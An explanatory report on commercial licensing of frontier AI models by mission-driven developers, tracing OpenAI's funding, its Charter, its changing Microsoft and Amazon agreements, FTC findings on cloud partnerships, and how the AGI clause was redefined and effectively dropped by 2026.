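# Commercial licensing of frontier AI models by developers with a public-benefit mission

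## Why developers with a public mission license their models

Commercial licensing of AI models means giving other organizations permission, usually for payment, to use a model or the knowledge behind it on agreed terms, while the developer keeps ownership. Software companies have worked this way for decades. The practice draws more scrutiny in AI because some of the developers that license their models also say they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and have promised to put that purpose ahead of sales. Whether those promises constrain them when revenue and mission conflict depends a good deal on why they started licensing.

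OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now operates through a company that the nonprofit controls. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models to businesses and the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 to compete with it. His rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to the news page techyes (2026). Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people.

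OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Each also has a controlling body that can appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's controlling body is a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares.

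### From training to sale

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI began selling in 2020, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. To make a frontier model, a developer uses thousands of specialized chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer.

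When training ends, only the developer has the model. Its staff test and use it first, then a few outsiders get access, and then paying customers. GPT-3 roughly followed this path. In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, which lets customers send text to a model running on someone else's computers and get text back. Many OpenAI teams were already using it for research. Outside access began with a private beta for companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before it could go live. That September, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services. OpenAI could have stopped at any of these points, keeping the model internal or serving only some customers.

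### Why a nonprofit went looking for investors

OpenAI's founders expected to fund it through donations rather than customers. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its chairman in 2019, first planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless. Press reports took the larger figure at face value. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), for example, described the nonprofit as endowed with $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving much less, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

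The plan failed because of the cost of compute, the chips and electricity used in training. In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and it kept needing more machines. Emails that OpenAI (2024) later published show that in June 2017 Sutskever, then its research director, attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he wrote, extra machines had only let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, so a university could still compete with Google. But researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and the smallest cluster worth having was now 10 to 100 times larger.

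A month later, Sutskever estimated the costs. OpenAI had 600 GPU chips and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He guessed that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. OpenAI's spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cost less than $10 billion in total. Donors could have covered the cost of the 5,000 GPUs, but $10 billion was about seventy times everything they ever gave.

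Kahn pointed out that rivals had a further advantage because many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time. Good researchers were also expensive. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Musk cut back his support and left the board in February 2018. That December, he wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they should find "billions per year immediately or forget it."

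OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so the selection deserves some suspicion. But the two sides agree on the need for capital. In a court filing excerpted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk accepts that by 2017 the founders feared AGI would cost more than charitable donations could raise. The two sides disagreed over control and over whether the for-profit arm had taken over the charity. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but the defense had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), so we can't infer much about the mission from the verdict.

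In March 2019, OpenAI responded to the shortage by creating a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board, with a cap on what each investor could earn (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. For the time being, the company would develop new technology, "not commercial products", and it hoped to settle how investors would get their return only after it had created safe AGI. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to OpenAI's Charter came before their financial interests.

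### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is about a page long and remains the fullest statement of what the organization said it would give up for its mission. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI wrote that it would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that goal. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic definition sets no test for "most", and a system could be very dangerous without meeting it.

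The next sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another party's interest, such as a trustee's duty to the beneficiaries of a trust. The directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI plainly foresaw conflicts with its duty to humanity, because in the same paragraph it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, but it named nobody who could enforce the duty on humanity's behalf.

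OpenAI's most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In March 2019 OpenAI repeated the idea to its new investors, telling them it was willing to merge with such an organization even if the investors got nothing.

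It would be very unusual for a business to stop competing with a rival, as OpenAI has promised to do under certain conditions. But the promise lets OpenAI judge whether the rival shares its values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is to building AGI, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI thought poorly of its competitors' safety work, it could keep competing with them without breaking the promise.

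The Charter also explains why OpenAI needed so much money. It states that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over AGI, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An organization that disagreed could study safety on small models or press governments to act, and live on donations. OpenAI needed far more money because it had decided that it must build frontier models itself.

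The Charter's present standing is unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but by then the organization had cut its formal mission statement to one sentence that doesn't mention safety. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates that change to 2024. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept the mission but left out both the fiduciary duty and the pledge to stop competing. He expects instead that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) also found less emphasis on AGI itself than in 2018. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration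 of power. This position differs considerably from the Charter's pledge to stop competing.

### The 2019 case for licensing

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In a post by OpenAI (2019) the same day, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was producing a sequence of increasingly powerful systems, each of which needed a lot of capital for compute. Building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost, he wrote, but it "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would therefore license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market.

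The post does not explain why licensing should disturb a laboratory less than a product would. Presumably the partner takes on the selling, the customer support and the pressure to ship features, and the researchers carry on as before. The plan protects the mission by limiting licensing to "some" "pre-AGI" technologies, so OpenAI picks what to license and never licenses the system the Charter is about under these terms. By 2023 OpenAI had made the exclusion of AGI explicit on its website. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quoted the site's statement that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

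Kahn asked Brockman how OpenAI's deal with Microsoft fitted with its founding philosophy of keeping AI out of corporate hands. Brockman saw no contradiction, replying that OpenAI was free to license a technology or keep it back. Licensing was meant to pay for building AGI, he explained, and if licensing some pre-AGI technology ran contrary to the mission, "we won't do it." A later Fortune article described the terms the same way, with Microsoft as preferred partner for whatever OpenAI "chooses to license".

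The part of the argument about focus lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI released an API, which it called its first commercial product. It now reported that selling the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus" on general-purpose AI; Brockman had feared nearly the opposite. The lessons of real-world use or the need for revenue may have changed OpenAI's mind, since the announcement mentions both. The case for licensing had lost the reason that set it apart from ordinary selling, and now rested on the claim that OpenAI could sell its lesser systems and hold back the most important one.

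### What the argument needs to be true

That claim holds only if the developer can tell when a system is too important to license, can refuse its funder, and can operate without the revenue it turns down.

AGI is harder to recognize than the phrase "pre-AGI" suggests. Brockman's 2019 post describes it as a system that masters a field to world-expert level, and masters more fields than any one human. A brilliant scientific adviser that could not hold down an office job might pass this test but fail the Charter's. In 2023 OpenAI left the decision to the six members of its nonprofit board, yet earlier that year it had called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If so, the most capable system that Microsoft may license will be almost as powerful as the first AGI, which it may not license. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat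 that such a decision was unusual for a board but that he saw no legal obstacle to it, though he did not vouch for the board's ability to decide correctly.

In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, a text model far weaker than GPT-3, for fear of what people might do with them. Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". The excess caution did little harm, but the episode shows how poorly even the builders could judge a system's importance in advance, and their next error might be too little caution.

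Brockman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI believed it had the right to refuse its funder a license, but the contract was secret. Microsoft held what Brockman called a significant but not majority stake, was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board that it had not yet taken up, and was becoming OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A laboratory in that position can refuse a license, but it would be refusing the company that runs its computers. OpenAI maintained that Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". Casey, who had not seen the agreement either and was guessing, doubted that an investor would agree to be owed nothing: "That just doesn't sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate." The two companies later rewrote the terms that depended on AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison,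 2026) concludes that the clause was no longer in effect by April 2026.

Forgoing licensing revenue was probably easiest for OpenAI at the start. In March 2019 OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and no product, so leaving a model unlicensed would have meant giving up income it had never counted on. By June 2020 it described commercial products as one way "to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". In 2023 Altman told the Financial Times that he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, because "training expenses are just huge", and in 2026 he wrote about buying huge amounts of compute while revenue was still relatively small.

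Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of sales, although they fall due over time and sales have been growing fast. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it could afford to keep one model off the market for a while. But if it stopped selling frontier models, it could not pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

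## What a license gives the partner and what the developer keeps

A developer that depends on sales can still decide how much of a model to hand over. It may sell access only through its own API, or give customers the weights, which they can run for as long as they like. Companies tend to call almost any arrangement in between a partnership, so it is hard to tell from a deal's name who controls the model afterward.

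### Five forms of access

Developers provide frontier models in five main ways, listed here from the least control given up to the most:

| Form of access | Who runs the model | Who sees the traffic | Who can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer, often on rented computers | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| Sale through a cloud distributor | The developer, if the distributor only sells access | The developer sees requests; the distributor sees who buys and how much | The developer, within the limits of the distribution contract |
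| Weights hosted by a partner | The partner | The partner, which may share some data | The partner, with new versions from the developer |
| License to the underlying IP | The partner, including versions it has modified | The partner | The partner, until the license ends |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs each copy | Each holder, for their own copy only |

One contract can combine several of these arrangements. A cloud company may sell access to a model, host its weights and hold a license to the methods behind it, while the developer also runs its own API.

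The differences matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a researcher discovers, a month after a model's release, that phrasing requests in an odd way makes it give working instructions for sabotaging a water plant. The developer wants to fix the flaw and find out who else has exploited it.

If the model is available only through the developer's own API, the developer can act within hours. It can block requests that use the phrasing, retrain the model or switch it off, and every customer gets the change at once because there is only one service. If it keeps logs, it can search them for people who used the phrasing and close their accounts. It can't take back instructions people already have.

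The developer usually still relies on another company's computers. OpenAI's GPT-3 API ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Microsoft (2020). But renting out the servers doesn't entitle a cloud company to run the model for its own customers.

A cloud distributor sells access to a developer's model in its own online catalog, beside models from other developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes three such catalogs, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, and Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog. The delivery company DoorDash used Bedrock to get the models behind its voice assistant. All three cloud companies resell Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

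If the developer still runs the model offered in the distributor's catalog, its fix for the water-plant flaw reaches the distributor's customers as quickly as the developer's own. Tracing misuse is harder because the developer may see only an account number, and then it needs help from the distributor, which knows who its customers are.

The distribution contract can also affect how the developer first releases a model. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud up to date with those on its own API, so it couldn't release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. A cautious developer might prefer to spend the first month selling a model only through its own API, where it can monitor the traffic and might catch flaws early. Under that contract, it would need its partner's consent.

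When a partner hosts the weights, it runs the model itself. Microsoft has advertised its Azure OpenAI service as offering the same models as OpenAI, with Microsoft's own private networking and content filtering. After discovering the flaw, the developer of a model hosted this way would have to send the partner a corrected version and wait for the partner to install it. The partner has good reasons to act quickly, and its own filters might block requests that exploit the flaw sooner. But the developer can't see those requests unless the partner shares them, and if the partner is slow or disagrees about the danger, the developer can rely only on its contract.

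A hosting partner may also choose customers that the developer would not. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* described advanced talks for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's irritation suggests that it had no simple way to veto the sale.

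A license to the underlying intellectual property (IP) goes further by letting the partner build the technology into its own products and perhaps develop new models from it. The sabotage flaw might then exist in a dozen modified versions that the developer has never tested, and a filter designed for the original might miss it in some of them. The developer can warn the partner, share its fix and, if the contract allows, suspend the license. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computers and data to do so.

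With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected model and ask everyone to switch. But it has no logs to search and can't delete the old copies, and anyone who wants the sabotage instructions will keep one. Legal terms can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing them requires finding the user. Open weights do have advantages. Outside researchers can study the flaw and repair it themselves, and customers needn't worry that the developer will cut them off. FTC staff noted that, as of January 2025, none of the flagship models of Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google had open weights.

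### The exclusive GPT-3 license

In September 2020, three months after opening its API, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, giving it rights that no API customer had. Microsoft could use GPT-3's "technical innovations" in its own products and in AI services for its customers. Neither company published the contract, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft received the weights or the code. But the license probably gave Microsoft more than any approved API customer could have, because otherwise there would have been little point in announcing it.

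Microsoft called the license exclusive in its headline. OpenAI left that word out of its announcement and stressed that the deal had "no impact" on access to GPT-3 through the API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. Existing users could keep building on the model, and OpenAI would keep accepting new users.

Once OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, it could no longer offer the same rights to a university, a government or another cloud company, even if it thought that doing so would serve its mission. API customers lost nothing they already had, however, so MIT Technology Review went too far when it wrote, in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), that a laboratory meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." Microsoft presented the deal as a way to democratize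 AI and make it available to everyone from researchers to hobbyists. An exclusive license is an odd way to do that, although Microsoft could reach far more people through its products than OpenAI could at the time.

### What the FTC found in unpublished contracts

Later contracts were also secret, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the FTC. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over agreements and internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies provided information through September 2024. FTC staff removed names and many figures before publishing their findings, so it's often impossible to tell which company a finding concerns.

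Besides a product to sell, more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to test it or use it commercially. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn to build frontier models until its own could compete. According to another document, a cloud company hoped to learn the "art" of refining such models faster than it could alone.

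Employees carried some of this knowledge between companies. At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, where they might spend most of their time and develop products jointly. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about IP and technology. A developer can replace a faulty model, but it can't take back what a partner's engineers have learned about training one. It can only forbid them to use that knowledge, and it would struggle to detect a breach.

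At least one cloud company also had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. A model can gain some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, so a partner with this right can benefit from the stronger model's training even if it never receives the weights.

FTC staff found that the cloud companies learned a lot about their partners' businesses too. At least one could see customer counts for its partner's own API and followed weekly revenue trends. A cloud company that runs a catalog can also see which models its customers use, and at least one compared use of its own models with use of other developers' models when making business decisions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make models that may compete with their partners'. One of the five companies described a risk of cloud partners "cloning" the developers' research.

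In return, developers got access to large corporate customers, engineering support and cheaper computing. They still owned their models, but they couldn't easily move to another cloud. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that are available only on the company's own cloud, and a developer that switches may have to rewrite the software that controls the chips. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

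These findings show what some contracts permitted by late 2024, but the FTC staff did not assess whether any of it was illegal or harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in the FTC's press release, arguing that such partnerships can create lock-in and reveal sensitive information. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners backed the report only in part.

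### The October 2025 terms

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. The summary that OpenAI (2025) published is much more specific about IP than anything either company released about GPT-3. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights, and the agreement sorted OpenAI's technology into several groups:

| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
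| Research IP: the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, including models meant only for internal use or research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and IP related to data center hardware and software | Outside research IP; Microsoft keeps its rights, with no separate end date in the summary |
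| Consumer hardware | None |

The architecture is a model's design, inference code runs the model after training, and fine-tuning code adjusts it further. Microsoft kept its rights to all three. Their exclusion from research IP means only that the earlier end date for research IP does not apply to them. The rights to weights and code presumably last as long as the rights to the models they belong to. Microsoft therefore had less reason to worry about losing what it takes to run OpenAI's models than about losing the methods for making new ones.

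The treatment of internal models matters more for OpenAI's mission. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell might keep it for its own research. Under these terms, Microsoft would still have rights to that model, because research IP includes models meant only for internal use. It is unclear from the summary whether Microsoft would receive the weights automatically or have to ask for them. Once the research rights ended, OpenAI could keep an internal model to itself, but if it released the model before 2033, Microsoft's rights to models would presumably cover it.

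OpenAI had originally promised to license only pre-AGI technology, but Microsoft now had rights to models made after AGI for as long as seven years. The condition about "appropriate safety guardrails" might prove important, but the companies did not publish what it required or who would judge whether guardrails were appropriate. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

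The same agreement allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish these criteria either. The criteria probably set a maximum capability, since a company with exclusive rights to OpenAI's best models would not want OpenAI to give equivalent ones away. OpenAI now had to satisfy a commercial contract before it could release a model's weights to the public.

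Finally, the agreement restricted which clouds could host OpenAI's products. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies, but any resulting API products had to run exclusively on Azure. Non-API products could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also provide API access to US national security agencies whichever cloud they used. These rules required a clear distinction between API and non-API products, and that distinction became a problem four months later.

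### The Amazon deal and the end of exclusivity

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents. The two companies would also adapt OpenAI models for Amazon's customer-facing products and build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Bedrock.

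The word "stateful" mattered because Microsoft's contract let it keep the exclusive right to host stateless APIs, while Amazon would host the stateful environment. As VentureBeat explained, a stateless API treats every request as a separate event, so a customer who wants the model to remember a conversation has to resend the earlier messages. A stateful service keeps track of previous work, the tools in use and the user's permissions.

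On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed. Microsoft still had its exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products. Any stateless API calls from a partnership with another company, including Amazon, would run on Azure. Frontier would also run on Azure, so Amazon would distribute a product that Microsoft hosted.

The line between stateless and stateful services can be unclear. A language model doesn't remember earlier requests. In a stateful service, other software stores the history and passes it to the model each time, so the model may in effect still be answering a series of stateless requests. Amazon's lawyers could reasonably argue that customers were buying the whole environment, and Microsoft's could reasonably argue that they were buying access to OpenAI's models with some extra software around them.

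By March, Microsoft was considering a lawsuit against Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when its contract required customers to access its models through Azure. An unnamed source who knew Microsoft's thinking warned that it would go to court over any breach of the contract, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). But in public, Microsoft said it was confident OpenAI would honor its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

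OpenAI had a strong reason to settle the matter because, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended. Microsoft never sued. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the plan to sell on AWS directly triggered new negotiations, which Altman and Nadella reportedly conducted themselves.

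OpenAI and Microsoft announced their revised agreement on April 27, 2026, two months after the Amazon deal. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

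Microsoft did keep one privilege, which is that OpenAI's products must launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, the "and" means that Microsoft loses its priority only if it is both unable and unwilling to support a product. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, more naturally interpreted the exception as applying if Microsoft is either unable or unwilling. Under that reading, OpenAI could launch a product elsewhere first if Microsoft refused to support it, perhaps because Microsoft thought it unsafe.

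The April summary doesn't mention research IP. Microsoft may still have the rights it obtained in October, or the companies may have changed them without announcing it. This is a serious omission for anyone judging whether OpenAI can withhold a dangerous model, because those rights determine whether Microsoft can still claim access to a model that OpenAI keeps internal.

Microsoft and OpenAI both gained some freedom. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quoted, said Microsoft could now offer whichever models were best and was working with Anthropic to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. He said OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud companies. By the end of July, Amazon had invested its full $50 billion in OpenAI and held a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

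Microsoft could enforce its exclusivity because it had a contract and was prepared to go to court. OpenAI could not end the commitment by announcing that circumstances had changed. The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license was supposed to protect the public, but the public was not a party to the contract. Microsoft and OpenAI were therefore free to drop the exclusion by mutual agreement, as they did in October 2025.

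The end of exclusivity also makes it harder for OpenAI to act alone if it discovers something like the water-plant flaw. It can still correct its own API immediately, but the more cloud companies host its weights, the more of them it has to persuade to install the fix, and each may have customers who don't want a product to change or disappear suddenly. Microsoft's license runs through 2032, and neither company has disclosed a term that would let OpenAI suspend the license if a model proved dangerous.

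## Contract terms that change when AGI is reached

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a term, later known as the AGI clause, that would end some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. This gave OpenAI a way to keep its most powerful models from Microsoft. Most contracts end on a date or after a breach, but this clause depended on a scientific achievement that nobody knew how to measure and that one of the two parties had the right to declare.

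An AGI clause needs a definition of AGI, someone with the power to declare that it has been reached, perhaps someone else to check that declaration, and a list of the rights or payments that change afterward. Between 2019 and 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the definition, added a check, and shortened the list until very little remained on it. OpenAI held the power to declare AGI in every version that gave anyone that power.

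### From a test of work to a test of profit

The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Taken literally, the contract's definition is harder to meet because a single system must outperform humans at most of this work. A collection of specialized models that did so together might satisfy the Charter but not the contract.

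Such a definition gives a board or a court little guidance. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares it to Justice Potter Stewart's remark that he knew obscenity when he saw it. The article points out that it may be impossible to measure a system's economic performance before the system is deployed, or while legal and ethical concerns slow its use. A cautious developer would have the most trouble measuring it. If OpenAI kept a dangerous system in the laboratory, it would have little evidence that the system could do most jobs. The definition is also easy to misstate. The Daily Star describes systems that outperform "most humans" at valuable work, whereas the contract requires systems to outperform humans at most of that work.

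By 2023, OpenAI's website said that the six members of the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. That year, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed an agreement that added a financial requirement. OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI had given to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The requirement became public only in December 2024, when The Information reported it in a passage that Willison reproduces.

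The word "only" makes profit a necessary condition, so OpenAI may also have had to meet the older definition. The systems just had to be able to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first. A forecast might have been enough, though one of $100 billion in profits is easy to dispute.

The $100 billion figure seems to have come mostly from what OpenAI owed Microsoft. California Insider reports that a January 2023 Microsoft memo, which came up when Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit, put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion. If the $100 billion included that sum, the contract's test for AGI was close to a test of whether OpenAI could pay Microsoft in full.

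Microsoft's target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. If the AGI threshold grew with it, by the start of 2028 OpenAI would have needed systems able to earn Microsoft alone about $159 billion before inflation (92 × 1.2³). A system that qualified as AGI one year could then have failed to qualify the next, even if it performed just as well.

Under the terms that The Information reported, OpenAI's board could not keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring on technical grounds that it had been reached, although OpenAI's website in late 2023 gave the impression that it could.

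### The expert panel

The agreement of October 2025 took away OpenAI's final say. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. The summary that OpenAI published uses three different triggers, and it is easy to read past the differences:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI, with no mention of who had to confirm it.
- The limits on computing power for Microsoft's own AGI work with OpenAI's IP applied until someone declared AGI.
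- Only the panel's verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue or cut short its research rights.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for reaching it.

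Altman and Nadella both seemed to doubt that AGI was a useful concept. Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella had belittled the idea of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone, as The Decoder noted in another article. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. That may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, but the experts on the panel would have needed a standard written down in advance, since a great deal of money depended on their answer.

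On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." The contract therefore contained a definition, but the companies did not include it in the statement. It could have been the Charter's wording, the profit test or something new. The profit test seems the least likely because it was based on the maximum that early investors could receive. After OpenAI restructured the previous October, those investors owned shares with no upper limit on their value, and Microsoft held about 27% of the business.

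Two months later, the companies announced terms that don't mention AGI. Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in OpenAI's words. That phrase led Willison to conclude that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge agreed.

Reaching AGI no longer affects the payments, exclusivity, or the license to models and products. The companies left the October terms for research methods out of their April summary. If those terms still apply, a small part of the AGI clause remains in effect.

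### A declaration on January 1, 2028

Suppose OpenAI declares on January 1, 2028 that it has built AGI. The table shows what would happen to Microsoft's position under three sets of terms. The 2019 column is based on OpenAI's public descriptions of the arrangement and leaves out the 2023 profit test.

| | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares, then the panel verifies | Irrelevant to the payments; unclear for research methods |
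| License to the AGI system | None | Through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Apparently through 2032; no mention of guardrails |
| License to earlier models | Probably continues | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods | Unclear | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Unclear |
| Exclusivity | Could not cover AGI | Ends, either at declaration or at verification | Already over |
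| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Unclear | End after verification, perhaps with some installments still due | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |

Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft would get no rights to an AGI system, but what would happen to its rights to earlier models is less certain. Willison describes the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology null and void. If so, Microsoft would have to remove OpenAI's models from its office software. OpenAI's own wording from 2023 excluded only AGI from the license. On that reading, Microsoft would keep its rights to everything developed before AGI and get nothing more, which fits better with the phrase "pre-AGI technologies".

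Microsoft would probably still have copies of the older models too. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). This suggests the exclusive GPT-3 license included the weights.

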